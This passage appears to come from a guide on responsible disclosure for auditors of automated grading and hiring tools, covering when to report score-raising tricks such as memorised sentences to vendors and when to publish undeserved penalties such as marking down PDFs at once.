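An auditor can reduce the risk by reporting a trick to the provider before publishing it, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Li and colleagues shared their findings with the team behind the grading service. The auditor should set a publication date at the start, because a provider that can delay publication indefinitely has little reason to hurry.

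The auditor should also withhold some similar edits from the vendor, in case the vendor blocks only the stock sentence that the auditor reported. If the withheld edits still raise the score after the fix, the vendor has not corrected the underlying fault.

When the disclosure date arrives, the auditor doesn't have to publish everything. The auditor could report that memorised sentences add an average of 0.17 points and describe the test without printing the sentences. Other researchers couldn't repeat the test exactly without them, so the auditor could provide the full set on request. Withholding the sentences only delays gaming, since anyone who knows that memorised sentences raise scores can write some and try them.

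Delaying publication harms applicants when the fault is an undeserved penalty. If a hiring tool marks down PDFs, more applicants receive scores that are too low every week before the finding is published, though they could avoid the problem by changing the file format. The auditor should normally publish that kind of finding at once and use the waiting period only for tricks that raise scores undeservedly.
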